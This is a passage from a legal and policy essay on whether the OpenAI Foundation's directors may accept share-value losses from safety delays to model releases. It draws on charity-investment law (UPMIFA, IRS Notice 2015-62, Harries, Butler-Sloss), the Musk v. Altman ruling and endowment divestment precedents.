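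Conflicts of interest would matter more than the size of the loss. All four Kirby Foundation directors owned large blocks of Alleghany shares, so the court required proof that the 1985 swap was fair in both price and process. It required this even though two of them had stayed out of Alleghany's board meetings on the deal, because they had voted on it as directors of the charity. The court upheld the swap only after examining the negotiations, in which the charity's lawyer had spent over a month pushing for a higher price.

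A delay is not a sale between the foundation and the company, so judges might not apply the same test to it. But the court worried that directors with an interest in Alleghany might favor Alleghany over the charity, and the same worry applies to OpenAI foundation directors who also sit on the company's board. An independent committee's approval would have protected the Kirby deal, which suggests that a careful decision by disinterested SSC members would be the hardest to challenge.

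### Who can take the directors to court

When a charity exists for all of humanity, nobody has a special claim on it, so the attorney general acts for everyone. A patient who might have benefited from a larger Alzheimer's program can't sue the foundation for ordering a delay, and someone who fears a model that the foundation allowed onto the market generally can't sue over the directors' duties either.

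Delaware's attorney general complained in *Oberly* that this left the beneficiaries dependent on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that state law gave the office that burden, and that an attorney general who doesn't challenge a deal in effect ratifies it on the beneficiaries' behalf.

This makes the attorneys general of Delaware and California the most important enforcers for OpenAI. They negotiated the foundation's power to halt releases, so they are unlikely to sue it for using that power. A suit over a reckless release seems more likely, but their lawyers would need technical evidence held by OpenAI, and they might learn of the danger only after it had done harm. They could then ask a judge to change the board. In *Oberly*, the attorney general wanted the court to appoint enough independent directors to end the Kirby family's control of its foundation.

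Fellow directors may also be able to sue. The Kirby siblings could ask the court to review their brother's conduct even after losing their board seats. A director of OpenAI's foundation who believed that the others had sacrificed safety for the share price might be able to do the same, though it would mean a public fight with the rest of the board.

Donors have a more limited ability to sue. In her January 2026 order, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk could sue under California law to enforce conditions he said he had attached to his gifts of about $38 million, even though much of the money had passed through donor-advised funds. The sponsors of these funds legally own the money and take a donor's advice on where to give it. She relied partly on a 1964 California decision that let people with a "special interest" in a charity supplement the attorney general's work.

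Donors have limited rights, which do not include supervising the board. Fortune (2025) reported that, in an earlier ruling, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim that OpenAI's directors had a financial interest in a planned transaction, because neither Musk nor his fellow plaintiff Shivon Zilis was still involved in OpenAI. Someone who gave money on the written condition that OpenAI put safety before profit might have a case over a reckless release. Few such donors are likely to come forward, since the nonprofit received hardly any donations in 2024.

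### What Musk v. Altman decided

Musk's lawsuit could have produced the first judgment on what OpenAI owed as a charity, but it was decided on timing. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely" (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

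Musk filed the suit in August 2024, and the law gave him three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so he would be too late if he knew, or should have known, the important facts before August 2021. OpenAI could point to the draft terms for its for-profit arm that Altman sent him in August 2018. Musk had also written in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he discovered the full extent of the change only in 2023.

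The verdict form shows that jurors answered only the questions about time limits, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) pointed out. But the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* quotes Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, as saying that the jury had found Musk's claims to be "stories, not facts", and that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit.

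The court thus never decided whether OpenAI had broken a duty to its charitable purpose, or even whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. OpenAI (2025) had argued that Musk had no trust to enforce and that his donations were for its general purposes. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers called the question "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Her 2026 order left it for trial because the evidence about Musk's conditions conflicted.

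Whether Musk's $38 million created a trust could affect how much freedom OpenAI's directors have. If it did, the stricter rules of trust law would apply to the money, and he could argue that they also covered some of what OpenAI built with it. But the conditions he alleged were that OpenAI stay open source and remain a nonprofit, so a ruling that it had broken them would not have settled how directors should weigh a delay against the value of the foundation's shares.

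The case also shows a problem with relying on private plaintiffs. Musk owned a rival AI company, xAI, so OpenAI could accuse him of suing to hurt a competitor, an accusation an attorney general would not face.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an appeal. An appeal would be hard to win because appeals courts usually defer to a trial court's findings of fact, including findings about what someone knew and when. If Musk won, the case would probably return to the trial court for further proceedings on whether a trust existed and whether OpenAI had breached it.

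## Whether charities may accept lower returns for their mission

Charities often have to choose between the investment that pays best and one that better fits their purpose. American statutes and English court decisions set detailed rules for that choice. If those rules required every charity to seek the highest return, the OpenAI Foundation's directors would need an unusual justification for any delay that lowered the share price. If the rules allow a charity to accept less money for the sake of its purpose, the directors can lawfully accept that loss.

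### The American rules for charitable funds

Most American states, including Delaware and California, have adopted the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), a model law on how charities manage and invest their money. The Delaware Code's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* and the California Probate Code's *Section 18503* (2012) both require a charity to consider its charitable purposes whenever it manages or invests a fund. The people responsible must also act in good faith and with the care of an ordinarily prudent person.

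The act covers any fund that a charity holds exclusively for charitable purposes, not just endowments from donors, so it seems to cover the foundation's ordinary shares. But the last section of Delaware's version applies the act "solely to trusts and estates" within its definitions. Read literally, this would exclude the foundation, which is a corporation, although the definitions mention corporations. California's attorney general might still rely on California's version. Even if neither version bound the foundation, the act would be a good guide to what a court considers prudent.

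Microsoft can judge its OpenAI shares solely by what they will earn. Foundation directors who did the same would neglect the act's first duty, which is to consider the charity's mission, even if they valued the shares correctly. But this duty is only to consider the mission, so directors who thought seriously about it and then chose the higher return would also comply. The act therefore permits a costly delay without requiring one.

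Both states also list eight factors that a charity must consider where relevant, but the act gives them no weights. Two of them, the expected total return and the charity's need to make distributions and preserve capital, favor the forgone-grants argument. Another is an asset's "special relationship or special value, if any, to the charitable purposes".

In the worked example, a delay reduces the company's value by 5% and costs the foundation $9.5 billion. The expected return counts against that delay, but the need to make distributions hardly does, because the foundation plans to spend about $1 billion a year from a $190 billion stake. The shares' special relationship to the foundation's purpose is about as close as one can be, since the foundation exists to make AGI beneficial and the company is trying to build AGI. A director could reasonably conclude that the shares are worth holding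 even when the company is too cautious to maximize profit.

Delaware has added a clause under which a charity "may take into account social, environmental or governance values" where sustainable investment strategies fit its purposes. Other investors might use the clause for climate policy. For the foundation, careful testing before a release could plausibly count as a governance value, and such testing fits its mission better than it would fit most charities' purposes.

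### Almost everything in one company

Under UPMIFA, a charity must judge each investment as part of its whole portfolio. If a university had 1% of its endowment in OpenAI, a 5% fall in the share price would cost it 0.05% of the endowment. The same fall would cost the foundation nearly 5% of its wealth, because it owns little besides its stake in OpenAI.

The act requires a charity to diversify a fund unless it reasonably decides that "special circumstances" make a concentrated holding better for the fund's purposes. A charity must also decide within a reasonable time after receiving property whether to keep it, and the foundation received its shares in October 2025.

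A stock market listing would weaken the charity's best excuse so far, which is that shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell in large amounts. A July commentary in Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public, and warned investors about unresolved legal questions.

The foundation's ordinary shares protect its control only slightly, because its power to appoint directors comes from the Class N stock, so control would be a weak reason to keep them. If dismissing a company director takes two-thirds of all shares, selling every ordinary share would reduce the proportion of other stockholders needed from about 86% to 67%. Expected growth is an even weaker reason. It can hardly be a special circumstance, because anyone who puts everything into one company expects it to grow.

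California charities once faced an even more cautious standard. *An Introduction to the Law of Endowments* (2017), by the San Francisco law firm Adler & Colvin, quotes the state's Corporations Code, which requires a board to "avoid speculation" and consider the probable safety of its funds. Since 2016, a board that complies with UPMIFA has also met that standard.

Under these rules, the foundation can limit its losses from a delay by selling some of its shares, which is the law's usual remedy for a charity that depends too heavily on one company. If it sold half its shares at the March 2026 valuation and put the $95 billion into a broad mix of investments, a 5% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it $4.75 billion instead of $9.5 billion. Directors who keep the whole stake and then cite its size as a reason to release a model are partly responsible for the problem they describe.

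### Which shares are program-related

UPMIFA does not cover program-related assets, such as a museum's paintings, which a charity holds "primarily to accomplish a charitable purpose" and not primarily for investment. The museum doesn't have to sell some of its paintings to diversify, and nobody would criticize its directors because the paintings earned less than bonds.

The foundation's Class N stock fits this definition well because it holds the stock to control the company, not to earn money. The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release serves the same purpose, though that power does not come from shares.

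The ordinary shares look more like an investment. In September 2025 Taylor described the nonprofit's control as "paired with an equity stake", which treats the two as separate. OpenAI has also justified the stake by the grants it will fund. Someone who disagrees could answer that the foundation got these shares only because of its original work on AI, and that they give it more influence over the company.

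The classification affects both the duty to diversify and the way a delay counts:

| Program-related assets | Duty to diversify | Consequence for a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Class N stock only | Covers the ordinary shares | Using control is not an investment decision, but the fall in share price is an investment loss |
| Both kinds of stock | None under UPMIFA | The foundation holds neither mainly for money, so a lower share price is a weak objection |
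| Neither kind | Covers both | Directors must consider expected returns when they use their control, along with the mission |

The best answer is that only the Class N stock is program-related. Treating both kinds of stock as program-related would let the foundation keep everything in OpenAI forever, but the foundation would have to accept that it does not hold the shares mainly for their financial value. The forgone-grants argument assumes the opposite, that the shares are a fund for future grants. Such a fund is an investment, so the foundation would have to explain why it hasn't diversified.

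### What the IRS lets private foundations do

Federal tax law makes similar distinctions for private foundations. Aprill classes the OpenAI Foundation as a public charity, so the federal rules are only guidance here.

Section 4944 of the tax code taxes private foundations on investments that jeopardize their charitable purposes. Managers who knowingly take part can also owe tax. The law exempts program-related investments, which must have a mainly charitable aim. Income or growth in value can't be a significant purpose of these investments, and lobbying or electioneering can't be a purpose at all. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Private Foundation* gives the example of buying shares in a business to develop a lifesaving drug for poor countries, where the drug would not otherwise be commercially viable.

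The federal test for program-related investments is stricter than UPMIFA's state-law test for program-related assets, because it rules out any substantial financial purpose, not just a primary one. The foundation's ordinary shares would fail the federal test, since growth in their value is plainly a significant reason for holding them.

Many investments fall between the two extremes, serving a charity's purpose while earning money. Lawyers often call them mission-related investments. Morgan Lewis' *IRS Provides Guidance on Mission-Related Investments by Private Foundations* points out that the law has no automatic exception for them, so foundations worried that a lower return might bring a tax penalty.

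The Internal Revenue Service addressed that worry in Notice 2015-62, *Investments Made for Charitable Purposes* (2015). Managers may consider how an investment relates to the foundation's charitable purposes, and they need not choose only investments that offer "the highest rates of return, the lowest risks ...". The foundation can accept a lower expected return from an investment that furthers its purposes without owing the tax, as long as its managers use ordinary business care and prudence in providing for its short-term and long-term financial needs.

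The IRS described this as consistent with state investment law and cited UPMIFA's special-value factor. Adler & Colvin's *IRS Clarifies Position on Private Foundation Mission-Related Investments Under Section 4944* (2015) adds that a charitable motive may help keep an investment from counting as jeopardizing, even when earning income was also a significant motive.

Suppose a private foundation with OpenAI's mission could buy shares in either of two AI companies. One releases models as fast as it can and is expected to return 10% a year, while the other holds risky models back and is expected to return 9.4%. Over ten years, that gap is roughly equivalent to a permanent 5% loss of value. Under the notice, the foundation could buy the more careful company's shares if it could still meet its financial needs. It would be strange if a charity could accept that lower return to invest in a careful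 company but not to make its own company equally careful.

### The bishop and the Church's investments

England has no equivalent of UPMIFA's list for charities, and judges have worked out much of the law in two cases. The High Court judgment in the later case, *Butler-Sloss and ors v Charity Commission for England and Wales and anor* (Green, 2022), also discusses the earlier one. English law doesn't bind the foundation, but these cases address possible conflicts between a charity's investments and its purpose more directly than any American decision discussed so far.

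The earlier case is *Harries v Church Commissioners* (1991). The Church Commissioners held money to support Church of England clergy. The commissioners already avoided investing in armaments, gambling, tobacco and newspapers, and had a policy on companies in South Africa, which was then moving from apartheid to democracy. The Bishop of Oxford and two other priests thought the South African policy was too weak. They asked the court to declare that the commissioners had to consider promoting the Christian faith and could not invest in ways incompatible with it.

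The judge, Sir Donald Nicholls, refused both declarations as ambiguous and unnecessary. The commissioners already took their religious purpose into account, and a general ban on incompatible investments would not help them when church members disagreed about which investments were wrong.

His general explanation of the law became more influential than the decision itself. He said that trustees must use their power to invest to further the charity's purposes. They should normally start by seeking the highest return consistent with commercial prudence, because a charity with more money can usually do more for its purpose. The forgone-grants argument rests on the same basic premise.

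But Nicholls held that trustees should not invest in a type of business that conflicted with their charity's objects, even if avoiding it came at significant financial cost. His examples were cancer charities investing in tobacco, temperance charities in breweries, and Quaker charities in armaments. He doubted that the cost would be significant in practice, since trustees could invest in plenty of other companies.

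Trustees could also avoid an investment that might drive away donors or the people the charity helped, after weighing that risk against the financial loss. When the only objection was moral, they could avoid the investment only if doing so didn't risk significant financial harm.

Pension trustees have less freedom than charities to accept lower returns. In *Cowan v Scargill* (1985), trustees from the mineworkers' union blocked a pension investment plan that included overseas companies and energy businesses competing with coal. The court held that the trustees' paramount concern had to be the members' financial benefit. Unlike a pension fund, whose purpose is to provide money for its members, the foundation exists to benefit humanity, and its shares are at most a means to that.

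### Two trusts and the Paris Agreement

The Ashden Trust and the Mark Leonard Trust, with assets of about £42 million and £22 million, were charities of the Sainsbury family. Their main purposes included environmental protection and helping people in need. In 2020 their trustees drew up a policy to align their investments with the Paris Agreement's climate goals. The policy ruled out more than half of all publicly traded companies, according to the Charity Commission's lawyer. The trustees aimed to earn four percentage points more than inflation but admitted they could not tell how much money the policy might cost.

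The trustees asked the court to approve it because they were unsure how to read *Harries*. If that case absolutely banned investments that directly conflicted with a charity's purpose, they thought they had to exclude every company out of line with the Paris goals, whatever the cost. The Charity Commission, which regulates English charities, and the Attorney General wanted the court to clarify the law but thought the trustees hadn't properly weighed the financial loss.

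Green found no absolute ban on investments that conflict with a charity's purposes. Trustees who reasonably believe that an investment may conflict with those purposes may exclude it. They must balance all the relevant factors, especially how likely and serious the conflict and the financial effect would be. If they do this properly and arrive at a reasonable and proportionate policy, they have done their legal duty, even if a judge would have chosen differently.

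He approved the policy on these facts. The trustees had set a target return, consulted their investment manager and planned to check the results against benchmarks. He thought they would have been wise to write down their reasons more fully, but didn't require a precise estimate of the loss.

The test is easy to apply to the earlier example of a model that might help attackers disable hospital computers. A six-month halt would cost the foundation about $8.8 billion. Under Green's approach, the directors would weigh the chance and size of that loss against the chance and seriousness of an attack. They would have to show they had considered both, but they would not need an exact figure for either. The mission-only rule, however, may bar the SSC's members from considering the loss at all.

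### The Charity Commission's guidance

Lawyers disagreed about how much the judgment had changed the law. *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, a note in the Cambridge Law Journal, argued that trustees now had broader discretion than people had previously understood. The Charity Commission, the regulator, endorsed Green's principles in full in its November 2022 *Update on investment guidance following Butler-Sloss case*, but concluded that they did not fundamentally alter the law. It also stressed that trustees did not have to exclude investments for non-financial reasons and were free to seek only the best return.

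The Charity Commission's revised guidance, *Investing charity money* (August 2023), explains the same balancing test in plainer terms. A health charity may avoid companies that mainly make alcohol, tobacco or highly processed food. Trustees should record their investment decisions and how they reached them. They must act in the charity's best interests, which means doing what will best help it carry out its purposes. This is "not about preserving your charity for its own sake".

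A foundation director who considered a smaller endowment a harm in itself would make the mistake the guidance describes. To avoid it, directors need some idea of which grants the smaller endowment would prevent and how useful those grants would have been.

English charity law also recognizes social investment, in which a charity uses money both to achieve its purposes directly and to make a financial return. The return can be as little as part of the money back. The Charity Commission now uses this term for what it used to call programme-related and mixed-motive investments. The English category is therefore wider than the American exception for program-related investments, which excludes any investment with a significant financial purpose.

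In both countries, directors may accept a lower return if they carefully weigh the charity's purpose against the financial loss. Under UPMIFA, a court judges the decision by the facts at the time. Green's judgment likewise protects trustees who balanced the factors reasonably. If the foundation accepted a loss because test results suggested a serious danger, its directors would not have broken these rules merely because later tests showed the model to be harmless.

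### How large a loss is prudent

None of these rules sets a numerical limit on the loss a charity may accept. Nicholls wrote of "significant financial detriment" without defining it, and Green declined to turn the phrase into a fixed threshold. Critics can fairly object that this gives directors too much discretion. Wilberforce Chambers, a group of English barristers, commented that a supposed investment must at some point stop being one if it focuses on non-financial aims.

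The IRS's test is the most useful standard because it is based on what a charity needs. A 5% loss is easily prudent under this test, since the OpenAI Foundation could still pay its $25 billion pledge even if OpenAI lost half its value.

That measure favors the foundation because its pledges are small compared with its wealth. A court could reasonably ask about the grants the foundation would otherwise have made later. The court might also hesitate to apply a case about trusts with a combined £64 million to a loss of $9.5 billion. The percentages matter more than the amounts, but a larger sum could have paid for more good work, so directors should expect to need better reasons for giving it up.

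Nicholls suggested a sliding scale of this kind for investments that might upset a charity's supporters. The greater the risk of financial loss, "the more certain the trustees should be" that holding the investment would do harm. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's foundation would need little evidence to accept a two-week pause but strong evidence to accept a year's halt to its main products. But evidence about a new danger may be weakest when a delay would do the most good. Directors can partly solve this by ordering a short halt, using it to run more tests, and extending it only if the results justify it.

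Repeated delays also need to be considered together, because each might look prudent on its own even if the combined loss is large. If each of ten delays permanently reduced the company's value by 5%, the total loss would be about 40%, or $76 billion at the March valuation. UPMIFA's rule that investments be judged as part of an overall strategy supports reviewing the combined cost from time to time. The foundation's full board would be better suited to that review than the SSC, which has to follow the mission-only rule.

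### Personal morals and the charity's purpose

Another objection is that directors could use a charity's money to act on their own beliefs. Nicholls warned trustees not to use investments "as a means for making moral statements" at the charity's expense, adding that people who want to do that can use their own money. Green also urged care with decisions made on purely moral grounds, since a charity's supporters may legitimately hold different views.

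The objection has some force for AI because experts disagree about how dangerous advanced models are. A director who had always feared the technology might call any delay a safety measure, and the foundation could then give up billions because of that director's private opinion.

But the foundation's mission concerns the effects of AGI, so protecting people from a dangerous model is part of its purpose, whereas avoiding South African shares was not part of supporting clergy. Whether a decision serves the mission depends on the reason for it. Halting a model because tests show it can break into hospital networks does serve the mission, but halting it because a director dislikes computer-generated art would be much harder to justify. So would opposing every delay out of a personal conviction that faster technological progress is always good.

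The trustees in *Butler-Sloss* made their decision easier to defend by using the Paris Agreement, a standard they hadn't invented. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. A halt based on those thresholds looks less like personal morality than one based on a committee member's unease. If the SSC halts a model that the thresholds would allow, the SSC would be wise to record the specific evidence that worried it.

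### Holding shares and running a company

All these rules were made for people deciding what a charity should own. A safety delay is different because the foundation keeps its shares and changes what the company does.

UPMIFA applies to "managing and investing" a fund, which arguably includes an owner's use of its power over a company. On that reading, the act would require the directors to consider the expected return, while the mission-only rule would require the SSC to ignore stockholders' financial interests. Treating the foundation's control as program-related avoids this conflict. The SSC can then decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and the full board can decide separately how many ordinary shares the foundation should keep.

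English practice on shareholder voting comes a little closer to an act of control. The Charity Commission accepts that trustees may use their votes to influence a company, either to protect the value of their investment or to support the charity's purposes more directly. The trusts in *Butler-Sloss* had already sold their fossil fuel investments under an older policy, but kept single shares in those companies so they could press for greener policies at shareholder meetings. They held those shares for influence rather than income, much as the OpenAI Foundation holds its Class N stock, but a single share in an oil company does not give a charity the power to close a well.

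A cancer charity that sells its tobacco shares may lose very little, because it can buy others that may pay just as well. The foundation cannot recover the cost of a delay by reinvesting, so its $8.8 billion loss from a six-month halt could be permanent. The English cases are therefore less reassuring here, because Nicholls thought that a charity avoiding a harmful industry would rarely lose much.

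A delay can also do far more good than selling shares. When the cancer charity sells its tobacco shares, another investor buys them and the company keeps making cigarettes, but a halt at OpenAI keeps the dangerous model off the market while researchers work on it. Suppose the charity instead controlled a drug company and learned that one of its medicines might cause tumors. Selling the shares would protect the charity's reputation and perhaps its money, but patients would keep taking the medicine. The charity would serve its purpose better by keeping control and making the company withdraw the drug, even if its shares lost value.

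## Endowment divestment as a precedent

The law lets charities accept a lower return for the sake of their purpose, but that doesn't show how much they have been willing to lose. The best evidence comes from divestment, in which trustees sell investments, or refuse to buy them, for reasons other than money. American campaigners have pressed universities, pension funds and foundations to divest from companies operating in South Africa under apartheid, from tobacco and from fossil fuels. Many trustees refused, and most of those who divested gave up very little. This limits how far defenders of a costly safety delay at OpenAI can cite the campaigns as cases where trustees put principle before profit.

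### South Africa

In the 1980s, students built encampments on American campuses and demanded that their universities sell all shares in companies doing business in South Africa. By 1988, only 155 universities out of thousands had divested to any degree, according to *Divesting University Endowments* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2026). Two-thirds of those sold only their shares in companies that refused to sign the Sullivan Principles, a pledge against discrimination in South African workplaces. Harvard reportedly divested from 15 companies and Yale from 17.

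Divesting from such a short list of companies cost universities almost nothing. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff cite a 1986 analysis by Grossman and Sharpe, who found that selective divestment would not change the usual measures of a portfolio's risk and return. Excluding every company with South African business would have cost more, because universities would have had to shift their investments from large international firms to smaller domestic ones.

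The University of California was the main exception. Its regents refused to divest broadly until the state passed a law promising to cover any resulting legal liability. They then sold $3.1 billion of investments, at an estimated one-time cost of $118 million, or 3.8% of the amount sold. OpenAI's company directors have similar protection when they follow the mission-only rule.

Derek Bok, then Harvard's president, rejected broad divestment because he thought it would be expensive and would not help. He argued that selling would pass the shares to owners who "have no qualms" about apartheid. He preferred to keep the shares, vote them in favor of better policies, and pay for scholarships for Black South Africans. A 1999 study by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan gives his doubts some support. It found that the boycott had no significant measurable effect on South Africa's economy.

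### Baltimore's pension funds

One dispute over South African divestment produced a detailed judgment on how much trustees may give up. In 1986 Baltimore's city council ordered its employee pension funds, which held about $1.2 billion, to sell their investments in companies doing business in South Africa. The trustees sued, arguing among other things that the order changed their duties of prudence and loyalty and so broke the city's contracts with its pensioners. Maryland's highest court upheld the order in *Board of Trustees of the Employees' Retirement System v. Mayor of Baltimore* (1989).

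The order was far broader than Harvard's or Yale's selective sales. It excluded 120 of the companies in the Standard & Poor's 500, and those 120 made up about 40% of the index's value. The trial judge found that the funds would have to sell 47% of their shares and 10% of their fixed-income investments, such as bonds.

The expected cost was still small. Replacing the investments would cost a one-time $750,000, or one-sixteenth of 1% of the funds. After that, the funds would lose $1.2 million a year, or a tenth of 1%. Lower earnings and new fees on short-term cash would account for $900,000 of that, and the extra trading that smaller companies' shares require would account for $300,000. The judge thought pensioners would bear only half of these costs, because the city took half of any earnings above 10%. No witness would say that the funds' shares would earn a lower percentage return.

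These figures were forecasts made at a trial. The order let trustees suspend the sales for 90 days at a time if returns were poor, and the trustees of two of the three funds had done so repeatedly. By November 1987 their two-year period for selling had not begun. The judgment is therefore good evidence of what the judges would tolerate, but it doesn't reliably show what divestment finally cost.

The Supreme Court of Maryland reasoned that prudence requires a reasonable return, not the highest possible one. It thought it unwise to bar trustees from considering social consequences whenever doing so would cost "even a penny more". If the cost was *de minimis* (too small to matter), the trustees would not breach their duty of prudence or, ordinarily, their duty of loyalty. The court was also reassured that the trustees could suspend the sales if divestment became imprudent.

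The *de minimis* limit protects a pension fund's members from more than a trivial loss. The court had good reason to protect them, because they may not share the city council's view of South Africa, but the OpenAI Foundation has no such members.

The foundation could not rely on the Baltimore limit for an expensive delay anyway. One-sixteenth of 1% of a $190 billion stake is about $119 million. In the earlier example, a delay that lowers the company's value by 5% costs the foundation $9.5 billion, or 80 times as much. Defending that delay requires a better argument than that its cost is negligible.

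### Tobacco

Fewer universities divested from tobacco. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found that only five of the 25 largest university endowments made a significant divestment, and four of them have since reversed it. The best-known cases were Harvard, Michigan, Johns Hopkins and the University of California in the 1990s and early 2000s, and Dartmouth in 2012.

Harvard's decision to divest from tobacco was surprisingly casual. Bok had demanded "rational arguments" from the students who wanted the university to divest from South Africa, but by his own account he made the tobacco decision on the day his wife suggested it, apparently without further analysis of his duties to the endowment.

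The reversals show how easily a trustee can undo a divestment. A university that changes its mind can buy tobacco shares again at the market price, losing only any extra return they earned in the meantime. The OpenAI Foundation can also end a delay early, but that won't bring back customers who have already moved to a rival.

### Harvard and fossil fuels

Harvard's long debate over fossil fuel divestment raised most of the arguments on both sides. In 2013 its president, Drew Faust, refused to divest. She wrote in Harvard's *Fossil Fuel Divestment Statement* that donors had given the money for academic aims, "not to serve other purposes, however worthy". The endowment paid for more than a third of the university's spending, and she wrote that excluding a major part of the world economy would come at "a substantial economic cost".

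Faust also doubted that a sale would achieve anything, because universities owned a tiny fraction of the fossil fuel industry and others would buy their shares. Harvard would lose its influence as a shareholder while still heating its buildings with the companies' products.

Students sued in November 2014, asking a court to order Harvard to sell its fossil fuel investments. In *Harvard Climate Justice Coalition vs. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2016), the Massachusetts Appeals Court upheld the dismissal of their case because they had no standing, meaning no legal right to bring it. Enforcing a charity's duties was the attorney general's job. Students could sue only over a personal right that set them apart from other students and the public, and the court found their claims about harm to their education too speculative. It also refused to let them sue on behalf of future generations.

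In March 2021 campaigners took their complaint to the attorney general instead, Griffin and Simauchi report in *Divestment Activists Allege Harvard’s Fossil Fuel Investments Violate State Law*. They argued that Harvard's fossil fuel holdings, worth an estimated $838 million, contradicted its charitable purposes, which UPMIFA requires it to consider. They also called the holdings imprudent because oil companies had performed badly and remained "a losing proposition".

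Harvard changed course in September. Lawrence Bacow, Faust's successor, announced in Harvard University's *Climate Change* that the endowment had no direct investments in companies exploring for or developing fossil fuel reserves and did not intend to make any. Harvard did not believe such investments were "prudent", given the need to decarbonize the economy and the university's duty to support its teaching and research. It would keep its existing stakes in private funds that owned fossil fuel companies until those funds wound down.

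Six months before the announcement, Bacow had defended the same holdings as consistent with the university's duties. Longstreth and Chung (2021), who supported divestment, thought the announcement might have been "a timely defensive move" because the attorney general was still considering the complaint, which Longstreth had joined. No ruling forced Harvard to act, so the episode is weak evidence of what the law required.

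Harvard's divestment is also weak evidence that the university accepted a loss. Corporate Knights (2021) reported that fossil fuels had fallen from 11% of the endowment in 2008 to 2% by the end of 2020. If Harvard had replaced the remaining 2% with investments earning one percentage point less a year, its overall annual return would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points. Faust's warning about cost made more sense when the holding was larger. Her warning also covered the difficulty of policing outside managers who pool many clients' money.

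Energy prices soon undercut the complaint's financial argument. Energy was the best-performing sector of the S&P 500 in the year to June 2022, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Endowment and the Environment* (2023). Harvard's fossil fuel exposure rose slightly above 2% even though Harvard was trying to divest, an increase that Harvard Management Company's *2023 Climate Report* (2024) attributed entirely to commodity prices. The exposure had dropped back below 2% by June 2023, according to Harvard Magazine's *Climate-Solutions Investments Exceed 1 Percent of Endowment Assets* (2024).

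OpenAI's directors could make the same mistake as the divestment campaigners if they defended a delay by predicting that caution would raise the share price. The prediction might be right, but one good quarter for a less careful rival could discredit it. A defense based on the model's dangers would not depend on how the shares perform.

### The Rockefeller heirs and oil

The Rockefeller Brothers Fund had a clearer reason to divest than Harvard did. This charitable foundation was built on the Standard Oil fortune, and by 2010 it was spending its whole sustainable development budget on climate change. In 2014 it promised to sell its fossil fuel investments, citing what its *Fossil Fuel Divestment* calls the "moral tension" between those investments and its grants. Fossil fuels fell from 6.6% of its portfolio in April 2014 to an estimated 0.1% in March 2026.

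The Rockefeller Brothers Fund explained in its 2019 annual review, republished as *A Broader Vision of Our Assets*, that it could not give "financial backing to the companies our grantees oppose". Before it divested, the fund could profit from an oil company's success and then spend the profit on opposing that company's work. The OpenAI Foundation would be in a similar position if it earned money from a dangerous model and spent it on protecting people from that model.

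The fund did well after divesting. It earned 7.76% a year after costs over the five years to the end of 2019, compared with 6.71% for a benchmark of 70% shares and 30% fixed-income investments, according to CIO's *Rockefeller Brothers Fund Profits From Divestment*. The fund acknowledged some luck, because it began selling in 2014, when oil cost about $100 a barrel, shortly before the price fell sharply.

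A later review by The Investment Integration Project, a consultancy, covered the ten years to December 2024. According to CIO's *Review Finds Impact Investing, Fossil Fuel Divestment Do Not Harm Returns*, it found a return of 7.76% a year, more than one percentage point above the benchmark, with 27% less risk. The five-year and ten-year returns are identical to two decimal places, which could be a coincidence but is a reason to treat the ten-year figure with caution.

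Neither result isolates the effect of selling fossil fuels. Those investments were only 6.6% of the portfolio at the start, so their replacements would have had to return about 16 percentage points more per year to account for a lead of 1.05 points. Other choices must explain much of that lead. The fund changed investment managers in 2014, and by 2026 private capital made up more than a quarter of its portfolio, according to Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Monthly report* (2026). Its returns show that a charity can divest and still prosper, but not that divesting made the fund richer. In ImpactAlpha's *Without oil, Rockefeller Brothers Fund demonstrates mission-aligned outperformance*, the fund's president, Stephen Heintz, said he was "quite sober" about how hard it would be to sustain such results.

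The fund's new investment policy may be more useful to OpenAI than its returns. Before 2014, the policy was to maximize the fund's annual return over rolling ten-year periods. The fund replaced that goal with maintaining the endowment's real value, which meant earning enough to cover its required 5% annual spending, inflation, fees and taxes. This let managers consider more than "the highest possible returns", as its finance chief, Geraldine Watson, put it. The OpenAI Foundation could adopt a similar goal, which would be easier for it to meet because it plans to spend only about 0.5% of its stake in a year. Its directors could then ask whether a delay threatened that goal instead of treating every dollar of lost share value as a failure.

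### What selling costs today

Endowments find it harder to divest cheaply now than in the 1980s, when universities owned many shares directly and could swap a few for others. Most large endowments have since moved to index funds and outside managers, so a university that wants to avoid an industry may have to choose from fewer managers and pay them more. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff compare two funds from Fidelity, an American investment firm. Its total market fund charges 0.015% a year and holds 3,818 investments, while its sustainability fund charges 0.11% and holds 268. On $100 million, the sustainability fund would cost $95,000 more a year.

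The cost to returns is harder to predict. If many investors shun an industry, its shares may become cheap and earn higher returns for those who keep them. If governments restrict the industry or demand for its products falls, the investors who left early do better. Fossil fuel shares did badly in the years before the Harvard complaint and very well soon after it, so a study's result can depend on the years it covers. Even a large difference in returns matters little when the holding is small. If energy shares beat the rest of the market by 50 percentage points in one year, an endowment that had given up a 2% holding would miss a gain of about 1% of its total value.

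A delay at OpenAI could cost the foundation much more:

| Decision | Investments affected | Reported or estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore's pension funds leave South Africa | 47% of shares and 10% of fixed-income investments | About 0.06% of the funds once, then 0.1% a year |
| The University of California leaves South Africa | $3.1 billion | $118 million once, or 3.8% of the amount sold |
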